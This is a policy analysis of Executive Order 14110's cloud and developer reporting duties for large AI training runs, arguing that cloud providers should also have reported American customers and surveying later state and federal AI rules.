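The history of the provision explains the decision to use only IEEPA for reports on customers better than any legal barrier does. The identity checks on foreign customers came from Trump's 2021 cybercrime order. Covington described Biden's version as substantively similar, with AI training as the main addition, and noted that the department had asked for comments on the 2021 plan and then taken no further step. The drafters in 2023 therefore added a training report to an unfinished program that already had its definitions and declared emergency and already excluded American customers.

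The law did not force the drafters to limit the cloud duty to foreign customers. To cover domestic customers, they would have had to write a separate duty under the Defense Production Act and address the Stored Communications Act, which they needed to do for foreign customers anyway. A domestic duty carried somewhat more legal risk than one limited to foreign customers, perhaps enough to dissuade officials who saw little benefit in it.

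## What was each duty meant to achieve?

The two duties began as separate projects with different aims. The duty on cloud providers extended a 2021 plan to identify foreign hackers who rented American servers. In January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also linked it to the export controls that restricted China's access to advanced chips. The government wanted developers' reports so it could tell which AI models American defense companies could rely on and what dangers the models posed.

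No public source appears to show that the drafters of Executive Order 14110 considered checking developers' reports against those of cloud providers.

The hacking and defense purposes appear in the order and in the Commerce Department's drafts. The evidence for the link to chip controls comes from Raimondo's public remarks, and most of the evidence about who wrote the duties is second-hand.

### Hackers on rented servers

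Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, describes foreign hackers who rented American servers and used them to steal intellectual property and sensitive data or to attack critical infrastructure. They then destroyed the evidence and moved to other servers before investigators could get the records through legal process. Foreign resellers made it easier for them to rent servers undetected.

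Trump's order, which does not mention AI, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who opened an account. The department also had to propose rules for "special measures", which would let it forbid or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or by anyone in a particular country, if it found a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

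In the order's introduction, Trump wrote that providers must verify the identity of "persons obtaining" an account, but section 1 requires this only for "a foreign person". The introduction also mentions keeping records of "foreign transactions", so the broader phrase was probably loose wording rather than a plan to identify everyone.

### The 2021 consultation

The 180 days ran out on 18 July 2021. On 24 September, the Commerce Department published a list of questions instead of a proposed rule. One was whether providers could check foreigners while "minimizing the impact on U.S. persons", or whether they would in practice have to check every customer. Checking only foreigners is difficult because a provider does not know whether a new customer is foreign until it has asked.

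The department received 21 replies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the respondents generally supported making providers verify all prospective customers, although some thought skilled hackers would get around any check. Most said new rules would burden providers. At the time, providers usually asked new customers for an email address and a means of payment but otherwise kept no standard set of records.

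These replies are weak evidence on whether cloud providers should have reported AI training by Americans. The respondents were answering questions about hackers, two years before Biden's order introduced training reports, and the bureau summarized their views without counting how many held each one.

The bureau's January 2024 draft was a compromise that would have required providers to collect basic details from every prospective customer but verify the identities of only the foreign ones. Trump's order had also called for national identification numbers. The bureau dropped that requirement because respondents had persuaded it that checking the numbers would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary to establish identity.

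The bureau explained that providers would not have to verify American customers because the 2021 order addressed threats from foreign hackers and required checks on foreign persons. The exemption would end if a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or the customer resold some of its capacity to a foreign person. The bureau also asked whether providers should have to securely delete the details of accounts that only Americans owned and used.

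This passage seems to be the closest to an official reason for leaving out American customers, but it concerns identity checks and does not mention AI training. The bureau was explaining the limits of an order that Trump signed before anyone in government had proposed training reports. Biden could have set different limits for those reports, as far as the underlying statutes allowed.

### From hacking to AI training

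Biden added the training reports to the unfinished program from Trump's 2021 order and reused its definitions. In section 4.2(c), he also repeated that order's aims almost word for word, which were to address foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and to help investigate their transactions. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, Biden mentioned one new consideration, "developments in associated technologies", but did not explain it.

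In January 2024, the bureau explained that foreign hackers could rent large computing clusters and use them to train AI models that "assist or automate" their attacks. Its definition of the models that providers would report covers several stages of an attack, from choosing targets to remotely controlling a hijacked computer. It also covers spreading disinformation, which need not involve hacking.

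Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, gave the same purpose in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), saying that the draft put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". The law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise describes the training reports as one part of a wider program of customer checks. It warned that if the bureau defined the covered models broadly, it could receive reports on nearly every foreign party that trained an AI model.

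The documents are consistent about the purpose, but a very large training run has little in common with the problem Trump's order described. A hacker can rent a server cheaply under a false name and abandon it within days. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, for example 25,000 chips for 117 days, and would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A provider would normally learn a good deal about a customer before signing a contract of that size.

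Few criminal groups could afford to train a model large enough to be reported, and they could more easily misuse one that someone else had trained. A foreign government could afford the training or pay a company to do it. The training reports would therefore have been most useful against state-backed hackers, while the identity checks could have helped against any hacker who rented an ordinary server.

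### Chips that Chinese companies could still rent

American export controls restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips from cloud providers. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, a commentary on the January 2024 draft, notes that few rules governed these rentals. American cloud providers had no official responsibility for what their customers did with the machines, even if they were helping a foreign military.

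In an interview with Reuters on 26 January 2024, the day the draft became public, Raimondo said the United States could not have "non-state actors or China or folks who we don't want" using its cloud services to train their models, NDTV reported. She pointed out that the government controlled chip exports and that the same chips were in American data centers, so it had to think about "closing down that avenue for potential malicious activity".

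The same day, she spoke at an event held by the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*. She said the department was starting to require cloud companies to report every time a "non-US entity" used their machines to train a large language model. Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024) notes that she did not name any country at the event, but presents the plan as the next phase of a "tech war" between Washington and Beijing.

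Raimondo's remarks are good evidence of what the department wanted from the rule, because she ran the department and spoke as it released the draft. They are weaker evidence of why the White House had put the duty in the order three months earlier. Biden's letter to Congress gives only the cybersecurity reason, and the bureau's press release does not mention China or chips.

Some commentators put more emphasis on China than Raimondo had. GZERO Media's *Enter the cloud wars* describes the draft as "aimed chiefly at keeping China at bay". Raimondo had named China alongside non-state actors and others. The duty did not single out Chinese customers, so a provider would have had to report a Canadian company's training run on the same terms.

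The duty would have been a weak addition to the chip controls because it required providers to report a training run but not to refuse it. The department could have used the special measures to cut off a customer, but only over malicious cyber activity, which the 2021 order defines as an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. A Chinese company that rented chips to train a commercial chatbot would not have met that definition.

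The threshold was also too high to reveal much, since the largest known Chinese model at the time had used only about a third of that much computing power. Raimondo described the plan as covering any foreign customer training a large language model, which was much broader than the order's provisional test.

She told Reuters, in remarks reprinted by the Asia Insurance Post, that cloud companies should have to know which of their biggest customers were training the biggest models. She then asked what the government would do with that information and answered, "It depends on what we find," without committing the department to any particular use of the reports.

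On 2 January 2025, the House China Select Committee (2025) wrote to Raimondo that China was still getting access to American chips through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services outside its borders.

### What officials wanted to learn from developers

Biden's order gives the developer duty a different purpose, which is to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". It mentions national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure in particular. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in the Federal Register what the government would decide with the information:

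| What companies would report | What officials would decide |
|---|---|
| Who is developing large models, plans to or has the hardware for it, and what the models are like | Whether to stimulate development or support particular kinds of model |
| How developers train models to respond to different inputs, and how they test safety and reliability | How far defense companies can use a model, and whether the government must act to make products safer |
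| Cybersecurity measures, resources and practices | Which models are secure enough for products essential to national defense |
| Dangerous capabilities that developers have found | Whether to invest in countermeasures or in safeguards against theft and misuse |

The bureau wanted to collect the reports through its existing program of industrial surveys, although AI models were very different from the program's usual subjects. Agencies such as the Defense Department and NASA request these surveys, which usually cover companies' workforce, suppliers, finances and production. One of the program's purposes is to draw attention to declining manufacturing capacity.

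The bureau also wrote that other countries were building large models into their defenses, so American defense companies would have to do the same to remain competitive. It chose a quarterly schedule to get timely information on the safety and security of models and clusters without making reporting too burdensome.

These are the government's own statements of purpose, but the bureau was defending its use of the Defense Production Act and had good reason to describe every question in terms of national defense. An official who mainly wanted to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon would have had to write much the same justification. The published documents do not show which purposes mattered most to the people who drafted the duty.

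### RAND and the drafting of section 4

Jason Matheny, president of the nonprofit research organization RAND and a former White House official, had proposed a similar plan in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 2023. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He also recommended that the Defense Department's cloud contracts require providers to screen all customers before those customers trained large models.

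Matheny repeated most of this to a House committee in June but did not name the Defense Production Act (Matheny 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had also worked in the White House, gave a Senate subcommittee a related plan on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*).

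| | Matheny, April | Matheny, June | Alstott, September | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of large models | Report training runs | Report training runs | Keep models secure and undergo independent assessment | Report activities, security and test results |
| Size of run or model | 10^27 "bit operations" | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Size of reportable cluster | 1,000 AI chips | 1,000 AI chips | 10,000 advanced AI chips | 10^20 operations per second, about 101,000 H100 chips |
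| Whom cloud companies identify | All customers training large models | All customers training large models | Anyone running a very large computation | Foreign customers |
| How the government binds cloud companies | Defense Department contracts | Federal contracts | A legal requirement | Regulations |

Matheny did not define "bit operations". Export controls on chips measure performance by multiplying the number of operations by the bit length of the numbers. If he used that method, 10^27 bit operations with 16-bit numbers would be about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, fairly close to the figure he gave in June.

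Matheny and Alstott gave different purposes for the reports. In April Matheny wanted to keep "bad actors" from getting advanced AI, and in June he wanted to prevent accidental or intentional misuse. Alstott argued that the government needed to see the whole process of developing a powerful model, from the hardware to its release. Neither presented the reports mainly as a study of whether American industry could supply the military, although Matheny's April testimony was about the Defense Department.

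RAND appears to have done more than testify, but the evidence is second-hand. In a letter to Matheny released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order days before Biden signed it. Citing Politico, Cruz added that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. Those staff included RAND's "senior information scientist", a job title Alstott had used in his testimony.

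RAND described a smaller role. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson told Fox News Digital that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Both accounts of RAND's work could be partly true, since its staff could have written drafts without Matheny's involvement and the White House could then have rewritten them.

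Cruz opposed the order and called it a plan to control speech. He wrote that it let officials monitor every company even considering an AI model, although the reporting thresholds excluded nearly all of them. He also wrongly claimed that the order adopted all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony. Alstott wanted cloud companies to identify anyone who ran a very large computation, but the order limited these checks to foreign customers. Alstott also proposed that the government could hold back unsafe models, but the order made developers report their test results without requiring anyone's approval to release a model.

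The most important difference here is which customers were covered. RAND's public proposals covered both Americans and foreigners, while the order's cloud-provider duty covered only foreigners. If RAND staff did supply drafts of section 4, either they offered a narrower version than the one in RAND's testimony or someone narrowed the plan before Biden signed it. There appears to be no public account of which happened, or why.

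Later reporting on the White House staff does not answer this either. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, while working in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research center to help with AI policy. The article describes Buchanan's role in restricting chip exports to China but does not discuss the reporting duties.

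Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The article contains no statement from him about cloud providers. His work on chip exports might suggest that he saw cloud reports as a way to support that work, but this is a guess.

### Did anyone plan to compare the reports?

The order's phrase "ensure and verify" refers to the availability of safe and reliable AI, not to the accuracy of companies' reports. In the September 2024 draft, the bureau asked for comments on how often developers should report, how it should store their information and where it should set the thresholds. It did not ask how to confirm that the reports were true. The draft does not mention cloud providers or the January proposal.

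Different offices of the bureau were responsible for the two programs. The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services was in charge of the cloud provisions. The contact for the September draft worked in the Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, and the bureau planned to put that rule among its regulations on industrial surveys. The offices could have shared the information they received, but neither draft includes a procedure for doing so.

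Raimondo announced the survey of developers and the plan for cloud providers on the same day, apparently at the same Stanford event. Presenting the two programs together is not evidence that officials intended to compare the results.

RAND's testimony comes closest to connecting the two duties, since Matheny put companies' reports and the screening of cloud customers in a single recommendation. With both in place, an official could have noticed a customer whose training run was missing from the developers' reports. But Matheny did not mention this use in either of his statements, nor did Alstott in his.

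The drafters may have considered comparing the reports, despite the lack of evidence that they did. Executive orders rarely record the options that officials rejected, and no early draft of section 4.2 appears to be public. Such a draft, or an account by Buchanan or someone else who worked on the order, could show whether they considered the idea and rejected it.

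## Should cloud providers have reported American customers too?

Cloud providers probably should have reported American customers too, as long as the duty covered only very large training runs and required only figures that providers already keep for billing. It would have given the government a second report, alongside the developer's own, on runs by American developers that rent their machines. It would also have settled most arguments about which customers count as foreign. The benefit would have been modest in 2024, when few American developers could afford a run of 10^26 operations and the Commerce Department probably knew who they were.

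Few people asked in 2023 for cloud providers to report American customers. The order called for developers to report their own training runs and cloud providers to report foreign customers, and that division has largely outlasted it. Since 2023, state legislatures and members of Congress have written rules mainly for developers, while the newest federal rule on cloud computing concerns Chinese customers.

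### The case for covering every large customer

Under Executive Order 14110, whether a cloud provider had to report a large training run depended first on whether the customer was foreign, whereas a rule covering all customers would have considered only how much computing power they used.

Reporting American customers would mainly have given officials a check on American developers that rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of them had planned a large run without sending notice, officials would have learned from the provider's report that a customer was renting enough chips for such a run, and could have looked for a matching notice.

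Providers would also not have needed to determine a customer's nationality to decide whether to report. A Delaware subsidiary that rents computing power for its Korean parent, or a start-up whose French co-founder moves back to Paris, would have been reportable like any other customer. A foreign developer could not have avoided a report by setting up an American front company, although the report might still have named the wrong owner.

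These gains have limits. Providers would still have had to check customers' nationality under the program against foreign hackers, which came from Trump's 2021 order. A universal duty would also have added no information about models that Google, Meta or xAI trained in their own data centers.

### Who proposed it

Egan and Heim published their plan for customer checks in the month that Biden signed the order, so they were not responding to its omission of American customers. They wanted providers to check customers of any nationality whose use of computing power approached a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million to train. Providers would have set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without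 completing the checks.

Providers would have kept most of what they learned and told the government only about customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Most of the suggested warning signs pointed to foreign customers, such as a place on an American sanctions list or close ties to a country of concern. Two others, unclear funding and a request for far more computing power than the leading models needed, could have applied to an American company, but an ordinary run by OpenAI might have matched neither. The plan would therefore have extended identity checks to Americans without guaranteeing a second report on their runs. Egan and Heim still thought it could help the government verify that leading AI companies were keeping their voluntary safety commitments.

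In March 2024, Heim and colleagues pointed out that domestic developers were reporting their own runs while providers kept records only on foreign ones, even though domestic development could also create serious risks. They proposed that providers carry out customer checks on domestic developers of the most advanced models and collect information that could validate the developers' reports.

They also offered a lighter version, in which a provider would contact the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would keep more of the customer's business private. But a provider can't tell that a developer has understated a run unless it knows what the developer reported, so the lighter version would be better at catching missing reports than false ones.

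The Commerce Department received 522 comments on its January 2024 draft rule for cloud providers, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Many of the objections below come from three of those comments, none of which sought a wider reporting duty. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, wanted the department to drop the training reports or exempt providers covered by the Stored Communications Act. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and cloud companies, wanted it to withdraw the whole rule. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at a Georgetown University research center, supported the identity checks but wanted the training reports to wait until allied countries had similar rules.

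In October 2024, two nonprofits concerned with the dangers of advanced AI raised the issue of domestic customers in comments on the September draft rule for developers. The Future of Life Institute made the clearer proposal in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). It called for identity checks on domestic clients that use substantial cloud computing power, and a description of their intended use. The institute noted that the department had already proposed such checks for foreign customers and argued that similar information on domestic ones would give a fuller account of who could train large models.

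The institute also wanted developers to report which hardware they had used, which would have supplied the provider's name, a detail missing from the September draft. It wanted chip makers to report large sales too. Those reports would have given officials an outside source of information on developers that buy their own chips, but less information on Google, which designs many of its own.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) asked the bureau to add questions about computing clusters. Under its proposal, cluster owners would have provided identifying data on clients that bought significant amounts of computing power. This would have included some clients below the reporting threshold, since a customer just under it might be trying to avoid a report. Owners would also have estimated how much of each cluster was used for training. MIRI did not limit its proposal by nationality,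 and it did not mention that the department's other draft had such a limit.

| Proposal | Customers covered | What the government would receive | Did it name the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, October 2023 | All above a threshold | Reports on high-risk customers | No, the order did not yet exist |
| Heim and colleagues, March 2024 | Domestic as well as foreign developers of advanced models | Information to validate developers' reports, or only suspected violations | Yes |
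| Future of Life Institute, October 2024 | Domestic clients using substantial computing power | Identity and intended use | Partly, by contrast with the rule for foreign customers |
| MIRI, October 2024 | All large clients and some smaller ones | Identity, and the main use of each cluster | No |

### Privacy and trade secrets

The privacy objection is strongest against identity checks on ordinary customers. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that customers claiming to be American would have to send their provider a passport, a green card or perhaps a birth certificate. A driver's license would not be enough, because foreigners living in the United States can get one. Providers would keep copies in case of an audit, which would put journalists and dissidents at particular risk if the files leaked. The center somewhat overstated the need for these documents, since the January draft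 also counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, but location can be difficult to prove too.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also argued that a provider would have to verify every customer to be sure which ones were not foreign. It accused the department of effectively requiring a license to use the internet.

Both complaints are about identifying foreigners among millions of customers. A duty that began at 10^26 operations would have affected only a handful of companies, and providers can count the chips a customer uses without checking its nationality. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the European Union's mainly protect individuals and put fewer limits on data about companies. Providers would have reported that a particular corporation rented a certain number of machines for three months.

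The remaining worry is that the duty would grow. A threshold that at first covers only a few laboratories can be lowered, and MIRI was already asking for data on customers below it. The Center for Democracy & Technology also feared that the January draft's definition, which referred to "potential capabilities" that "could be used" for cyberattacks, might cover almost any large model. To reassure American customers, Congress or the department could have written the number of operations into the rule and required public notice and comment before lowering it.

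Trade secrets are a more serious problem, because the biggest cloud companies compete with the developers they host. Google and Amazon both rent machines to Anthropic and build their own AI models. The reporting form in the January draft covered a run's expected completion date, the customer's training practices and how the customer stored the trained weights. Developers would be reluctant to give a rival this information because it could reveal when their next model was coming and how it was made.

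The department could have met most of this objection with a shorter form. Providers already know the type of chip and the number of chip-hours because they bill for them, and Egan and Heim stress that their plan did not require access to a customer's code or data. The provider could have reported the capacity it had rented out, and the developer could have told only the government how it had used that capacity. MIRI's proposal is harder to defend on this point because providers would have had to find out how much of each cluster their customers were using for training.

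A developer can also split its work among several cloud providers. Egan and Heim warn that if these competing providers shared information about a customer to detect this, they could run into antitrust law. If each provider instead reported separately to one government office, officials could add up the customer's computing use without the providers having to communicate with each other.

Any such office would hold valuable information. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked the bureau to explain how it would protect developers' sensitive data. MIRI proposed several levels of secrecy, with the strictest for details such as training methods and the location of model weights. It accepted that a leak could do great harm but did not think this justified collecting too little. A provider's report limited to chips and dates would be among the less dangerous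 records to leak.

### Cost and lost business

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the department's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per identity check was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey of banks around the world, which found that reviewing a customer took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500.

Those figures matter very little for large training runs, though they would be alarming for a web host with 100,000 small customers. A run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, and $4,500 is about 0.003 percent of that. If 15 developers each had two such runs a year, 30 reviews at the highest price in the survey would cost $135,000. Delay could be a bigger problem than the fee, since 210 days is longer than many training runs. But Egan and Heim note that customers this large generally have to negotiate with a provider's sales staff anyway, and that the provider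 may already investigate them to make sure it will be paid.

Companies also complained about the burden of the developers' own reports. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked the bureau to collect them once or twice a year instead of every quarter. SIIA wanted the bureau to request only as much information as it and the companies could manage. A cloud report would have added to the total work, but the provider would have had to file it, and a well-drafted rule could have let the developer skip any question the provider had already answered.

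To reduce the burden of training reports, the coalition wanted a provider to be able to satisfy the duty by relying on a customer's certification about its model. That would have made the reports much less useful, because a developer that misled the government could have given its provider the same false information, and the provider's report would have repeated it.

Feldgoise and Dohmen were more concerned about lost business. They expected that if only American clouds reported training runs, foreign developers would have a reason to rent elsewhere, and allied governments would resent the US government collecting information on their companies. Losing those customers would hurt American providers and defeat the purpose of the rule, since the government would learn nothing about runs that had moved abroad.

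This is a good argument against the duty the department proposed, which applied only to the customers most likely to leave, but a much weaker one against adding Americans. An American developer that moved its training to a foreign cloud would still have had to report the run itself, and it would have had to find a foreign company with enough chips. Equal treatment might even have helped with the allies, because the United States would have been asking foreign companies to accept a rule that its own companies also followed.

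An American developer that disliked the duty could have avoided it more easily by building its own data center, which would have removed the outside source altogether. It seems unlikely that a short report would persuade a company to spend billions of dollars on buildings and power supply, but it would have given developers already considering this another reason to do it.

### Why not just ask the developers?

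At most 15 companies were above the bureau's thresholds in 2024, few enough for the bureau to contact each one directly. It could have asked every developer which clouds it used and demanded its contracts and invoices, without involving the providers.

For developers the government already knows, this would have achieved much of what a universal duty could. A company that submits a contract for 50,000 chips has committed itself to a figure that officials can later check. But every document would still have come from the developer, and officials can't question a company they have never heard of. The risk of missing a company was small in 2024, when an unknown American company would have needed roughly $140 million for a single run, but it grows as computing power gets cheaper. The small number of developers also weakens the objections about privacy and cost, since a duty that affects 15 companies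 is light.

Some commenters wanted a second source of information from inside the companies. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended a voluntary way for individual employees and third parties to report. The Future of Life Institute likewise wanted a confidential channel for workers, in case a company misled the bureau or its researchers disagreed about a result. An employee can reveal that a company left an alarming test out of its report, which no cloud provider could know. But the channel works only if someone takes the risk of using it, while a provider would have to report every time, so the two would have complemented each other well.

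### Does the number of operations measure risk?

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) objected to the thresholds themselves. The center, part of a technology policy think tank, argued that some models trained with a great deal of computing power are harmless, while smaller and better ones may be dangerous. It wanted the bureau to base thresholds on performance and adjust them as AI improved. It noted that the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had published draft guidelines in July 2024 for judging models by their capabilities.

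MIRI supported the rule but agreed with much of the criticism. Developers can make a model considerably more capable after its main training by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers, as OpenAI had recently done with o1. Training methods also improve, and MIRI cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held from October 2023 to December 2026, a developer could now use about 4 × 10^24 operations to match a model that once took 10^26.

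This objection has grown stronger. In December 2026, IT之家 reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had said most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations, so they would fall below the order's threshold.

Even so, MIRI thought computing power was the best measure available, and Feldgoise and Dohmen called a threshold based on it imperfect but probably the best option. The case for a computing threshold is particularly strong for cloud providers, because they can count chips and hours but have no way to test a customer's model, and nobody can measure a model's performance before the model exists. A performance threshold would also depend on tests that developers usually run themselves, which would make an outside check more valuable.

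The objection is therefore stronger against a fixed threshold than against provider reporting. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover more customers, but a run of that size still costs about $14 million at the same price per chip-hour, far more than most cloud users can afford.

More fundamentally, Feldgoise and Dohmen questioned the purpose of the reports, complaining that the department had not explained why it was more important to monitor the training of models than their use. Criminals could use a model that someone else had released, and some had already used Meta's Llama 2 in cyberattacks. A duty to report American customers would have needed an even better explanation, because foreign hacking could not have been its purpose. The natural explanation would have been that it let the government check the reports developers were already making.

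### California's SB 1047

American lawmakers came closest to a universal duty in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed that August, placed duties on developers of very large models and on anyone who operated a large computing cluster. It used the order's figures for the cluster, 10^20 operations per second and networking of over 100 gigabits per second, but left out the condition that the machines be in a single data center.

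Section 22604 applied whenever "a customer" used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. It did not mention nationality, so a cloud company would have had to treat OpenAI in the same way as a developer in Paris. The operator had to

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
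- keep the IP addresses used to reach the machines, with dates and times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request; and
- be able to shut down the customer's training and models promptly.

The section would have applied to more than training. An operator would also have had to check a customer that rented a huge cluster only to answer users' questions, because that customer would have been using enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill let operators collect a company's contact details instead of an individual employee's, which was a simple way to address one of the privacy objections.

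But SB 1047 would have required a cloud company to hand over its records only if the Attorney General asked for them, and the Attorney General would first have needed a reason to ask. The records would have shown whether the company thought its customer was training a covered model, which could have exposed a developer that had not disclosed the training. They would not have had to include the number of chips or operations or the dates of the run, so they would have done little to help check a developer's figures.

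The Attorney General could have compared the cloud companies' records with the safety protocols the bill required from developers. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to publish a protocol, with sensitive parts removed, and send the Attorney General a copy. An official who heard a rumor of a large run and found no protocol for it could have asked the cloud companies for their records.

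Until 2027, the bill would have covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. If a run just over 10^26 operations took 70 million H100 chip-hours, it would have cost more than $100 million only at prices above about $1.43 per chip-hour. The bill would have stopped covering such runs if prices fell below that.

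Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### The laws and bills that followed

A year later, the California Legislature tried again with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which leaves out cloud companies and has no equivalent of section 22604. The law has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require developers to give notice of each training run.

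New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

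Federal policy has also concentrated on developers. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in October that the framework amounts in practice to a licensing system. Either way, the government deals with the company that made the model near the end of development, long after any training run has ended.

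A separate rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers cloud computing. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster describes it as aimed at remote access to chips. The rule is much stronger than the 2023 reporting duty because the government can refuse a license, and it addresses the loophole in the chip controls that had worried Raimondo. It is also narrower, because the 2023 duty covered customers from every foreign country.

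Three proposals to regulate advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that month that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three includes cloud company reports on American customers among its main provisions, although a new regulator might be able to ask for such records.

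In the table, "none apparent" means that the main provisions include no such duty.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Must a cloud provider report a domestic customer's run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers, cluster owners, and cloud providers with foreign customers | No |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers and cluster operators | No, but it had to give records on any large customer to the Attorney General on request |
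| California SB 53 | In force | Developers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Developers | None apparent |
| June 2026 executive order | In force | Developers, voluntarily | None apparent |
| November 2026 rule on remote access to chips | In force | Companies whose chips serve Chinese customers | None apparent |
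| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed | Mainly developers | None apparent |

Lawmakers still want to check what developers tell them, but they have turned to auditors in Illinois, employees in California and government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act. These people can examine how a company tests its models, which a cloud provider cannot. But auditors and evaluators mostly see what the developer shows them and would have trouble discovering an undisclosed training run, whereas the cloud provider's billing records would show that the computers had been in use.
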